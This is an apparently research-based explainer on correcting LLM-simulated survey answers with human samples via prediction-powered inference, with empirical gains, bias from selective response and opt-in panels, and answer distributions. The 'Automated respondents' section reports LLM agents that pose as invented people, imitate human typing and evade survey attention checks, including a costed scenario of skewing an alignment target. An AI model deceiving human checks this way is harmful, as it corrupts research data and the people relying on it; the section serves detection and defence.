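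Having many questions also makes it easier to choose the weight λ. A developer could take it from similar earlier questions and fix it before seeing any new answers, which avoids the loss of precision from estimating λ in a small sample. With a large profile file, any fixed weight between zero and twice the best one gives a more precise estimate than leaving the model out. If the best weight is 0.3, any weight between 0 and 0.6 helps. The chosen weight could fall outside this range if the new question differs too much from the earlier ones.

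Learning more than a weight from other questions is harder. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses human answers to related questions to recalibrate the simulated answers, then corrects the result with human answers to the question being studied. In an audit of whether chatbots answer election questions differently for different users, this method substantially narrowed the confidence intervals when human ratings were scarce.

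However, they prove that shifting or rescaling the simulated answers adds nothing to tuned PPI in large samples. A shift cancels when the researcher subtracts S_n from S_N, and λ already adjusts the scale. Recalibration helps only if the relationship is curved, for example if simulated scores from 1 to 6 all correspond to similar human answers and only higher scores are informative. A yes-or-no simulated answer has only two values, so the relationship can't be curved, and the developer would need the model's probabilities instead.

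## How much precision simulated answers have added in experiments

Most of the calculations so far assumed a correlation between simulated and human answers. Several researchers have corrected simulated answers with human ones and calculated the gain in effective sample size. The gains are small, especially for opinions.

### Moral dilemmas

Broska and colleagues tested PPI on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. They estimated how features of a dilemma affect these choices, such as how much more often people spare the larger group. According to Hullman and colleagues, the test combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted by a language model. The corrected estimates were as precise as estimates from at most 11,275 human decisions alone, about 13% more than the 10,000 used.

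One human decision therefore added as much information as at least 78 predicted decisions. More predictions wouldn't have helped much, because a gain of 13% implies a correlation of about 0.35, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of predictions would have added only as much information as about 1,400 human decisions.

This was a fairly favourable test, because the model could base its predictions on the dilemma as well as the person. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) found that most models, like most people, would save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. But GPT-4's preferences were stronger than people's on various attributes. If 75% of people would spare the larger group and a model predicts that everyone would, its predictions are wrong for the other 25% and can't be used to identify them.

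Newer models may not solve this problem. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) compared 52 models and found that larger open models were closer to average human preferences, but updated versions of a model weren't consistently closer than earlier ones. Being closer to the average also doesn't necessarily help PPI, which gains precision only if a model predicts which decisions will differ from the average.

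### One hundred people and four kinds of simulation

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested corrections with a much smaller human sample. They used three questions from US surveys:

- What did you eat and drink in the past 24 hours? (8,500 people; the estimand was average energy intake, which was 1,766 kcal a day)
- Is your standard of living better or worse than your parents' was at your age? (691 members of Pew's panel)
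- How good a job do Supreme Court justices do of keeping their political views out of major decisions? (643 members of Pew's panel)

For each question, the researchers drew 100 people as the human sample and used the rest as the profile file. They knew the true average because everyone had answered the question.

The researchers simulated the answers in four ways. Two methods used only prompts, one containing a person's characteristics (including political party for the Pew questions) and the other adding a persona that a model had written from the person's earlier answers. The other two methods used fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of a task. One trained models on earlier rounds of the same survey, and the other on group-level results for 3,229 other Pew questions. The models were GPT-4o mini, which the researchers prompted but did not fine-tune, and three small open models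 (versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral) with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The table shows the average error over the three questions, as a percentage of the true value, and the effective sample size gain on each question with tuned PPI:

| Simulation method | Error without correction (%) | Error with tuned PPI (%) | Gain, diet (%) | Gain, standard of living (%) | Gain, Supreme Court (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
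| Characteristics only | 55.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Persona from earlier answers | 50.8 | 5.4 | 14.2 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey | 34.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned on other Pew questions | 86.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Correction reduced the average error from 35–86% to 3–5%, but the human average is itself unbiased, so using the human answers alone would also have removed the bias. On the diet question, the average of 100 people would typically be wrong by about 64 kcal, or 3.6%, if daily intake has a standard deviation of 800 kcal (an assumed figure). The corrected estimates for that question were wrong by 3.3% to 4.1% for every combination of model and method, although the uncorrected errors ranged from 3% to 360%. The remaining error evidently came from the human sample, and only the gain in effective sample size measures what the model added.

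Without the tuning weight, the correction made the estimates less precise. For every method and question in the table, 100 people plus the simulated answers gave only as much precision as 27 to 86 people alone. The average tuning weights were 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for standard of living and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the tuned estimates relied mostly on the human answers.

The smallest gains may not be real. With 100 people, the usual variance formula can show a gain of up to about 1% even if the simulation is worthless. This may also help explain why the reported gains shrank as the researchers increased the human sample from 50 to 200. With a large profile file, the true gain should instead rise slightly as the sample grows. For the two Pew questions, another explanation is that enlarging the human sample left fewer people for the profile file.

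The diet results also show that a simulation's average error is a poor guide to its value for PPI. Models fine-tuned on the same survey had an uncorrected error of 7% but produced a gain of 2.8%, while persona prompts had an error of 82% and produced a gain of 14.2%. The personas apparently gave better information about which respondents eat more than others, and the correction removed their average error.

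### Fine-tuning or correction

A developer with some human answers could use them to fine-tune the model, to correct its estimates, or both. Krsteski and colleagues compared different ways of splitting 1,000 human answers on the diet question between the two, averaging over 100 runs. The third column is calculated from the number of people left and shows the gain that fine-tuning would have to produce to match the plain average of all 1,000 answers:

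| Share of answers for fine-tuning | People left for correction | Gain needed (%) | Measured gain (%) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 800 or more | up to 25 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 600 | 67 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 60% or more | 400 or fewer | 150 or more | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Fine-tuning on more answers increased the gain slightly but left far fewer human answers for the correction. The researchers recommend using most of the answers for correction, and the error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning. The comparison with the plain average suggests that none of the 1,000 answers should go to fine-tuning if the only aim is to estimate one average.

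Fine-tuning makes more sense if the developer can reuse the model. Krsteski and colleagues recommend it when the simulation itself is the goal, for example to ask follow-up questions, because PPI corrects only the estimate, not the individual simulated answers. Developers can also fine-tune on old surveys without using up any new answers, but the two methods in the first table that did this had gains of only 1% to 3%.

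### Eighty-three outcomes in large surveys

Three questions are too few to generalize from. Wei and Zhu tested 83 outcomes. Of these, 37 came from the 2022 General Social Survey, which had 3,544 respondents, and 46 came from a 2017 US health survey, which had about 78,000. Most of the General Social Survey outcomes were opinions, such as whether the death penalty is right or whether the government spends too much on the military. The profile files were census surveys with more than three million people each.

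They compared language models with ordinary statistical models that they had trained on human answers, either from earlier rounds of the survey or, with cross-fitting, from the same round. The language models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, one version of which they had fine-tuned on earlier rounds. Their prompts contained 15 or 20 real people's profiles and answers as examples. These are the average gains for estimating a population average:

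| Predictor | Health outcomes (%) | Opinion outcomes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on earlier rounds | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| Trained on the same round | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Best language model | 2.6 | 2.8 |

For the opinion survey, a 2.8% gain is equivalent to about 100 extra respondents, and a 7.5% gain to about 270. GPT-5-mini was the best language model for health, and GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning was the best for opinions. The fine-tuned model wasn't the best for either.

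Gains varied widely between outcomes. The largest gains in the health survey were 34–36%, for self-rated health, physical limitations and minutes of vigorous exercise. In the other survey they were 21–23%, for computer use, home ownership, social class and whether marijuana should be legal. Of these four, only the marijuana question is about values. Census characteristics only weakly predicted many other social and political attitudes. When the researchers applied the statistical models to earlier years, the typical gain for attitudes was mostly between a few percent and 8%.

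The comparison may somewhat understate how much precision language models can add, because the estimator that Wei and Zhu describe has no tuning weight. A statistical model learns the right scale for its predictions during training, but a language model's predictions can be far too extreme. Krsteski's results show how much this can reduce precision. Tuning might narrow the gap between the two kinds of predictor, and the lack of it could also explain why language models did no better on health than on opinions.

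Language models did best on self-rated health, where GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.443 with people's answers and Gemini's at 0.422. A statistical model trained on answers to the same question reached 0.33 with 100 people, 0.46 with 1,000 and 0.49 with 5,000, so GPT-5-mini was almost as good as the model trained on 1,000 people. However, self-rated health is unusually easy to predict from a census profile, so a developer shouldn't expect the same accuracy on questions about values.

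### Why the gains are small

A person's values are hard to predict from a profile of age, sex, education, work and income. Two women with the same age, education and job can disagree completely about abortion. Religion and party are often among the best predictors of contested opinions, but Wei and Zhu's profiles left them out because the census survey doesn't cover them.

The trained statistical models give a rough idea of how much information the profiles contain. For opinions, they were trained on about 47,000 people from earlier rounds, and the average gain was still only 7.5%. A stronger language model with the same profiles could do somewhat better, since opinions change over time and the statistical models may have missed some patterns. Much stronger language models now exist than the ones tested, and they could plausibly close most of the gap between 2.8% and 7.5%. But a gain of 50%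 would require better information about the people.

Jessica Hullman offers a different explanation in *Validating language models as study participants*, attributing the modest gains partly to noise in human behaviour. But even with that noise, perfect information could make a sample of 100 people as precise as one of about 300 on a typical attitude question, while census profiles make it only as precise as one of 103 to 108.

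Models also don't always make full use of the information in their prompts. In Krsteski's Supreme Court question, party had a correlation of 0.51 with people's answers, so using it as the prediction in tuned PPI, without a language model, would have given a gain of nearly 30%. The best language model had a gain of only 6.5%, even though the profiles in the prompts included party. On the other two questions, GPT-4o mini had gains of about 10% with characteristics alone in the prompt, while the most informative single characteristic (sex for diet, income for standard of living) would have given about 5%. So stronger models may have more room to improve when profiles are rich. Until they improve, it makes sense for a developer to check whether one or two well-chosen characteristics would work better than a model.

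Drawing simulated answers at random, instead of using the model's probabilities, can also cost a lot of precision. If a model knows the exact probability of a yes for each profile, and the profiles account for a share R² of the variation in human answers, its probabilities have a correlation of R with those answers, while single draws have a correlation of only R². Averaging several draws for each profile recovers much of the difference:

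| Variation that profiles explain | Gain with one draw (%) | Gain with ten draws averaged (%) | Gain with the probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 5.6 | 11 |
| 25% | 6.7 | 24 | 33 |

In Wei and Zhu's test, the language models gave one answer per person and question, chosen with some randomness. Krsteski and colleagues' models also chose with some randomness. Both teams set it low enough to favour the most likely answers, so they probably lost less than the table suggests. Even so, the randomness may partly explain why fine-tuning helped so little. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the variety of real answers, which suits simulation but not prediction. Averaging ten answers per profile would be a cheap improvement, at about half a cent per set of answers.

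The simulation's set-up also affects the gain in precision. Cummins (2025) compared 252 set-ups for the same kind of simulation and found that they varied substantially in how well they ranked participants, which is close to what the gain depends on.

Hullman and colleagues also expect better correction methods to increase the gains. But tuned PPI already makes nearly the best possible use of yes-or-no predictions, so most of the improvement has to come from better predictions.

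### Earlier answers and interviews

If the profile is the main limitation, the obvious remedy is to give the model more information about each person. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025) argues that language models may do well at filling in missing answers for people who have answered other questions, and less well in new situations. Krsteski's results for GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in that study, partly support this:

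| Question | Gain with characteristics only (%) | Gain with persona from earlier answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diet | 10.2 | 17.8 |
| Standard of living | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| Supreme Court | 6.5 | 3.8 |

The gain of 17.8% was the largest for any model and method in the study, but on this question the model had the advantage of data on what the same person had eaten on another day. The personas made predictions worse on the Supreme Court question, which is closest to the contested opinions that alignment is concerned with.

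Krsteski and colleagues repeated the test with Twin-2k-500, a data set of more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions. They chose a question about the lowest payment a person would accept to join a vaccine trial with a 1 in 1,000 risk of contracting a fatal disease. The language models' gains were between 0.8% and 1.8%, even with personas or fine-tuning. When the researchers used people's own earlier answers as the predictions, the gain was 584%, so 100 people gave as much precision as nearly 700 would have without the correction. The correction can therefore add a lot of precision if the predictions are good enough. But a developer who already has everybody's answer to the question hardly needs a simulation, except to track changes over time.

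Long interviews might provide nearly as much information without asking the question itself. Park's interview-based agents matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own when asked again. Hullman and colleagues cite a similar figure of 88% for the digital twins that Toubia and colleagues tested on behavioural economics experiments. These figures can't be compared directly with gains of 10% or 20%, because they measure something different. In the earlier example, an agent with a score of 85% matched 68% of the answers. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, with errors equally common in both directions, matching 68% gives a correlation of only 0.36 and a gain of about 15%. If 68% of people say yes, agents that always say yes also match 68% of the answers, but the gain is zero.

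Evidence from outside survey simulation also suggests that more data about people doesn't guarantee good predictions. Wei and Zhu describe the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds from thousands of facts about their earlier lives. The best models explained about 23% of the variation in material hardship, 19% in school grades and less in the other four outcomes. Explaining 23% would give a gain of 30%, which would be good for survey simulation but far from enough to replace the human sample.

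Richer inputs are also expensive, because PPI needs them for every profile in the file and no census contains two-hour interviews. A developer could interview a random panel of 1,000 people once and build an agent for each. Each new question would then go to a different random 100 of them, while the agents answered for the other 900. If the agents' answers had a correlation of 0.5 with people's own, the resulting estimate would be about as precise as one from 129 human answers alone. The interviews would justify their cost only if the developer reused the panel for many questions.

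### How strong the correlation would have to be

The measured gains can be converted into correlations, which makes the studies easier to compare. The calculation allows for the size of each profile file:

| Test | Gain (%) | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas, best case | 13 | 0.35 |
| Diet, GPT-4o mini with earlier answers | 17.8 | 0.39 |
| Standard of living, GPT-4o mini with earlier answers | 15.7 | 0.40 |
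| Supreme Court, GPT-4o mini with characteristics only | 6.5 | 0.27 |
| 37 mostly opinion outcomes, best language model | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| 37 mostly opinion outcomes, trained statistical model | 7.5 | 0.26 |

The true correlation is at least 0.17, and would be higher if the predictions were badly scaled. The Moral Machine and GPT-4o mini results are each the best of several, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

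Whether a correlation of 0.17 to 0.27 is enough depends on what the developer wants from the simulated answers. In the earlier example, where a simulation cost $3,050 and an interview $40, the correlation would have to be about 0.67 to cover the simulation's cost with 100 respondents, and about 0.27 with 1,000. In the $4 million programme covering 2,000 questions, a gain of 2.8% would be worth about $110,000, more than the simulated answers would cost. Adding them would make sense, but the developer would still need 97% of the interviews.

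Simulated answers would have to predict real ones much better before a developer could interview noticeably fewer people. Interviewing a quarter fewer people without losing precision requires a correlation of 0.5 between simulated and real answers, and interviewing half as many requires 0.71. To reach 0.5 on opinions, predictions would have to explain about four times as much of the variation as Wei and Zhu's best statistical models did, and perhaps nine times as much as their best language model. A newer model with richer profiles would justify smaller human samples if it reached 0.5 on a broad set of contested values questions. Individual questions may reach 0.5 sooner. The gain for marijuana legalisation already corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42, so a developer could reduce the human sample for questions like that one and keep the full sample for the rest.

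## When the human sample is itself wrong

PPI adjusts simulated answers towards the answers in the human sample, so it can correct for a very bad model but not for misleading human answers. Human answers can mislead because the people who respond differ from those who don't, or because respondents don't report what they really think.

### Selective response

Suppose researchers invite a random sample and only some people respond. As the number of respondents grows, the PPI estimate with λ = 1 approaches

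E[f] + E[Y − f | responded],

which is the simulated average in the population plus the model's average error among respondents. The true average is E[f] + E[Y − f]. The estimate is therefore right only if the model's average error is the same among respondents as in the whole population, which means that response must be unrelated to the error. Wei and Zhu accept this limit and note that PPI doesn't correct for nonresponse that the survey's own weights have missed.

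A small difference in response rates between supporters and opponents can bias the corrected estimate. Suppose 55% of a population supports a policy, and 27% of supporters but only 22% of opponents respond. Support among respondents is then 60%. If the model's simulated support is 68% in the population and 70% among respondents, PPI gives 68 + (60 − 70) = 58%. The model overestimates support by 13 points in the population but by only 10 among respondents, so the corrected estimate is still 3 points too high.

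A larger sample makes this worse. The table assumes a very large profile file and a model that is wrong about 35% of respondents:

| Respondents | 95% interval (%) | How often such intervals contain 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49.9 to 66.1 | 89% |
| 2,000 | 55.4 to 60.6 | 37% |
| 20,000 | 57.2 to 58.8 | practically never |

In this example, PPI with λ = 1 is closer to the truth than the human answers alone, but only by luck. The respondents include slightly too many people for whom the model answers yes, and λ = 1 adjusts for this far more than the data justify. The best tuning weight is about 0.26, which gives an estimate of 59.5%. Tuned PPI removes only half a point of the 5-point bias because only that much comes from differences that the simulated answers capture. The rest arises because supporters were more likely to respond than opponents with the same simulated answer.

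### The 2021 vaccine surveys

Researchers can rarely measure this kind of bias, because they rarely know the true figure. Covid vaccination was an exception. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys of US adults with the official count of people who had received a first dose. By May 2021, all three were too high:

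| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4 |

The Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70% when it was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The Facebook survey's margin of error was tiny, while the smallest survey's much wider intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

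Bradley and colleagues explain the errors with an exact formula:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. With random sampling, ρ is close to zero and shrinks as the population grows. With about 255 million US adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of around 16 points, which is about the typical error of a random sample of ten people.

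The same formula gives the bias of PPI with λ = 1 and a profile file that covers everybody, if the model's error Y − f replaces the answer Y. Simulated answers therefore reduce the bias from selective response only if the model's errors vary less, or are less related to whether people respond, than people's answers are. If a model had given the same simulated share for the Facebook respondents as for the whole population, PPI would have returned 70%, however good the model was.

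Surveys elsewhere had similar problems. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37 points in a survey with a median of 25,000 responses, and 14 points in one with 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found a median error of 9.8 points across 34 German surveys. Some of this error may come from false answers rather than selective response, because the comparisons can't separate the two. Vaccination was also unusually politicised, but so are many of the questions that matter for alignment. Errors on a question such as whether abortion is wrong can't be measured this way, because no official record shows how many people think it is.

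### What weighting and doubly robust estimators can repair

Weighting corrects a sample that contains too few people of a known type. The share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points lower in the Facebook survey than in the population, and the survey didn't weight by education or race. Since people without a degree were less likely to be vaccinated, weighting by education would have removed part of the error.

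But the Household Pulse survey did weight by both education and race, and was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues also took one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey and weighted it only by age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. With those weights, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at that time. The difference must come mostly from recruitment. Axios–Ipsos used a panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, and its operator gave internet access to members who had none. The Household Pulse survey could reach only the 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had an email address or mobile number.

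A doubly robust estimator combines weighting with prediction. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed one for people's ratings of AI systems, using simulated ratings as an additional input. In simplified form, it is

θ = average of μ over the population + weighted average of (Y − μ) over respondents.

Here μ predicts a person's answer from their characteristics and simulated answer. The researcher fits μ to the respondents' answers by cross-fitting. The weights make the respondents resemble the population. This estimator resembles PPI, except that PPI gives every respondent's error equal weight. It also resembles the pseudo-answers of Egami and colleagues, but here the researcher has to estimate each person's chance of responding instead of setting it.

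The estimator is "doubly robust" because it needs only one of its two parts to be right. Suppose half the population is young, and 70% of young people and 40% of older people support a policy, so the true share is 55%. Only 30% of respondents are young, which gives a plain average of 49%. In the table, the wrong predictions are 60% for the young and 45% for the old, and the wrong weights treat all respondents equally:

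| Predictions | Weights | Estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 55 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 52 |

Guerdan and colleagues tested their estimator on one artificial data set and two that combined real chatbot conversations with partly artificial ratings. They deliberately made the raters and conversations unrepresentative and removed some ratings. Averaged over the conditions, 95% intervals from tuned PPI contained the true value no more than 3% of the time on any data set. Intervals from the best doubly robust version contained it 100%, 93% and 86% of the time. This was a large improvement, but the method still fell short of 95% on two data sets and did worst on the one with real human ratings.

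The doubly robust estimate also relies on the strong assumption that people with the same recorded characteristics would give the same answers on average whether or not they are in the sample. Suppose that within each age group, supporters are more likely to respond than opponents, so that support among respondents is 75% for the young and 45% for the old. Correct age weights now give 60%. A model fitted to these respondents predicts 75% and 45%, so the doubly robust estimate is also 60%. Neither the weights nor the model contains any information about the opponents who didn't respond.

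Weighting by more characteristics can help if they explain why people respond. Axios–Ipsos weighted some waves by party, which is related to both vaccination and taking part in surveys. But weighting requires a reliable population figure for each characteristic, and when the characteristic is a value people hold, that figure is usually what the survey is meant to estimate.

Where no such figures exist, a developer can at least report how much the answer depends on the assumption. If supporters are k times as likely to respond as opponents and a share H of respondents support the policy, true support is

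H / (H + k(1 − H)).

When H is 60%, true support is 54.5% if supporters are 25% more likely than opponents to respond, and 65.2% if opponents are 25% more likely. That range is about five times as wide as the usual margin of error for a random sample of 2,000 respondents, which is about 2 points and doesn't account for differences in response rates.

### Careless respondents in opt-in panels

The faults that follow are in the answers themselves, and neither weighting nor a doubly robust estimator can repair them.

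Cheap online surveys usually rely on opt-in samples, whose members volunteer in response to advertisements or offers of rewards. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples with three panels recruited from random samples of addresses. On 28 questions with reliable official figures, the average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the randomly recruited panels. For adults under 30, the opt-in samples were off by 11.2 points on average.

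Much of the error seems to come from people who click through a survey for the reward and tend to answer yes to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of all adults, 15% of those under 30 and 19% of Hispanic adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with only 1–2% in the random panels. In another test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

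Such respondents can badly distort results on values. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth and 48% opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances. When Pew asked its random panel the same questions, the figures were 3% and 23%. If a model's simulated share on the Holocaust question were exactly 3%, PPI with the opt-in poll as the human sample would change this accurate figure to about 20%.

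Careless respondents could explain the Holocaust result if they made up about 17.5% of the young respondents and all agreed with the statement, while the rest answered like Pew's panel. But if the same 17.5% had all opposed abortion, opposition would have been only about 36%, lower than the sample showed. So either there were more careless respondents, some of whom didn't agree with the Holocaust statement, or the sample differed from the population in other ways.

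Weighting can make this fault worse. Pew suspects that careless respondents sometimes claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions. If a survey has too few respondents in those groups, weighting gives more influence to the people who falsely claimed to belong to them. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) reports that answers from some groups in opt-in surveys remained highly biased after weighting.

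### Automated respondents

The human sample may also contain answers from language models. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that completes online surveys as an invented person, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human typing and mouse movements. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It never endorsed two items on a scale that measures desire for chaos, probably because of its model's safety training. Agents like this could make unpleasant opinions seem rarer than they are.

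This kind of contamination is especially harmful to PPI because it also makes the simulation look more accurate. In the worked example with 200 people, the researcher's model answered yes for 70% of the sample. Suppose agents answered for 40 of those people and gave the same answers as the model. On average, the "human" share answering yes would rise from 55% to 58%, and the apparent gain in effective sample size would rise from 9% to 21%. Real agents wouldn't match the model so exactly, but an unexpectedly high correlation between the model's answers and those of an opt-in sample is a reason to check who answered.

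Researchers disagree about how often AI agents answer surveys meant for people. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that an agent that can complete a survey from a link can't necessarily join a well-run panel and stay there undetected. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, later tested seven platforms with checks that only 2.4% of people failed when supervised in person. The checks were failed by 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on MTurk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. Some of the respondents who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

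A study that Prolific funded found fewer likely AI responses. It flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of those from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check its detection tool. Both studies found that the choice of platform matters a great deal and that careful screening helps. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among the supervised people. Without the flagged responses, MTurk's average fell to 1.22.

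Detection is harder when somebody knows the tests. An expert with full knowledge of them built an agent that was never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey, compared with a payment of $1, so nobody would use it to earn money, but an interest group might use it to influence an alignment target. If 50 of 1,000 respondents were such agents, all on the same side, they would move an evenly divided question by 2.5 points at a cost of about $310. In a sample of 100, five agents would have the same effect for about $31. The group would still have to get its agents into the panel, so checking members' identities is probably a better defence than attention checks.

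People can also ask a chatbot for help with their answers. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Chatbot help is a smaller threat to multiple-choice questions, which take a second to answer, than to questions that ask people to explain their values in their own words.

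### Real people, misleading answers

Random recruitment and identity checks don't guarantee frank or considered answers. The tuned PPI estimate is H + λ(S_N − S_n), where the human average H always has a weight of one. If embarrassment lowers H by 5 points, it lowers the estimate by 5 points at any λ, unless embarrassment also shifts the simulated answers by different amounts in the sample and the file.

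Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. People may claim to give more to charity than they do, or hide a prejudice from an interviewer. Where criticising the government or a religion is dangerous, people may also give false answers out of fear, or refuse to take part, which adds selective response to the false answers. In both cases, a simulation could in principle be closer to people's private views than the survey. PPI would then move the estimate away from those views, towards what people are willing to say.

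Anonymous online questionnaires reduce the pressure, and survey researchers also use list experiments. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with, while the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. If the average counts are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has revealed their own view. If people split evenly and independently on each harmless statement, a list experiment with 1,000 people has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is only as precise as asking about 70 people directly. It also doesn't provide the individual answers researchers need to calculate the model's error for each person.

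Many people have no settled opinion on a question until somebody asks, and the format then influences what they say. Pew Research Center warns that people who are unsure or confused tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Researchers can detect this by reversing the statement for half the sample. Suppose 60% of one half agree that lying to protect a friend is wrong, and 52% of the other half agree that it isn't wrong. The figures add up to 112%, so some people would have agreed with either statement. If this tendency raises both figures equally, each is 6 points too high, and the share who think it is wrong is 54%.

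Ambiguous wording can't be averaged away like this. Pew thinks many respondents find "is a myth" unclear, and on such a sensitive subject people may also choose an answer to express anger. In translation, the nearest equivalent of "justifiable" may suggest "legal" or "excusable". If that raises approval by 8 points in one country, a random sample of any size will include that error, and so will the PPI estimate. Giving bilingual respondents a randomly chosen version can help detect the problem, though they may hold different views from people who speak only one of the languages. Asking a few people what they understood by the translation would often be cheaper.

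When people form an opinion on the spot, there may be no true answer for researchers to recover. A developer could define the estimand as what people say in response to one exact wording. That would make the survey right by definition, but it would also make the choice of wording part of the alignment target.

### A small careful sample or a large cheap one

Pew's comparison gives a rough idea of what careful recruitment is worth. The table treats its average errors of 2.6 and 5.8 points as the bias of a typical estimate and adds the sampling error for a question that divides people evenly:

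| Human sample | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|
| 50 people from a random panel | 7.5 |
| 100 people from a random panel | 5.6 |
| 1,000 people from a random panel | 3.0 |
| 1,000 people from an opt-in sample | 6.0 |
| 100,000 people from an opt-in sample | 5.8 |

On these figures, about 93 people from a random panel are as accurate as an opt-in sample of any size. For adults under 30, where the average errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points, about 22 are enough. The real numbers are probably somewhat higher, because weighting makes samples less precise, and errors on questions about values may differ from those on questions about work and health. In smaller random samples, chance errors dominate, and a large opt-in sample may be the better choice. A developer who can afford a few hundred careful interviews should generally choose them over a large opt-in sample.

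Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random recruitment is no longer a sign of quality. They work for Verasight, which sells both random and opt-in samples, but they have a point. Even when a panel selects addresses at random, people decide for themselves whether to join. All three of Pew's random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because politically engaged people are more willing to join, while two of the opt-in samples were within 1 point. A random panel could therefore be misleading on values connected with civic duty or trust in institutions. A small survey isn't necessarily a careful one either. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized vaccine surveys, and two missed the official figure.

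These biases also reduce the value of adding simulated answers. For 1,000 people from a random panel, increasing the effective sample size by 10% lowers the typical total error only from 3.04 to 3.01 points. Reducing the panel's bias from 2.6 to 2.5 points would lower the error by more than twice as much.

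## Whole distributions, small groups and combinations of values

Most of the guarantees so far concern a single average, such as the share of people who say yes. Describing a population's values also requires knowing how people's answers to a question are distributed, how groups differ, and which views tend to occur in the same person. PPI extends easily to the full distribution of answers to one question. The main obstacle for groups and combinations of views is the number of human answers they require.

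### Correcting every answer share

Researchers can treat each option of a question as a separate yes-or-no question. Let H_k be the share of the human sample who choose option k, and let S_n,k and S_N,k be its simulated shares in the human sample and the profile file. The corrected share is

θ_k = H_k + λ(S_N,k − S_n,k).

All three sets of shares add up to 100%, so the corrected shares add up to 100% + λ(100% − 100%), which is 100% for any λ that is the same for every share. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) uses this kind of correction for the mix of message types that people write, and shows that it is unbiased if researchers randomly choose which messages humans code.

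In this invented example, 100 people say how often it is acceptable to lie to protect a friend:

| Answer | Human sample (%) | Simulated, same people (%) | Simulated, profile file (%) | Corrected, λ = 1 (%) | Corrected, λ = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 52 | 60 | 58 | 50 | 51.4 |
| Usually | 30 | 25 | 28 | 33 | 30.9 |
| Rarely | 15 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 15.9 |
| Never | 3 | 6 | 2 | −1 | 1.8 |

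A model may predict some answers better than others, but giving each option its own weight can stop the shares from adding up to 100%. In this example, weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 would make them add up to 100.4%. The common weight that minimizes total variance is the sum of the options' covariances divided by the sum of their simulated variances, with the usual factor of 1 + n/N.

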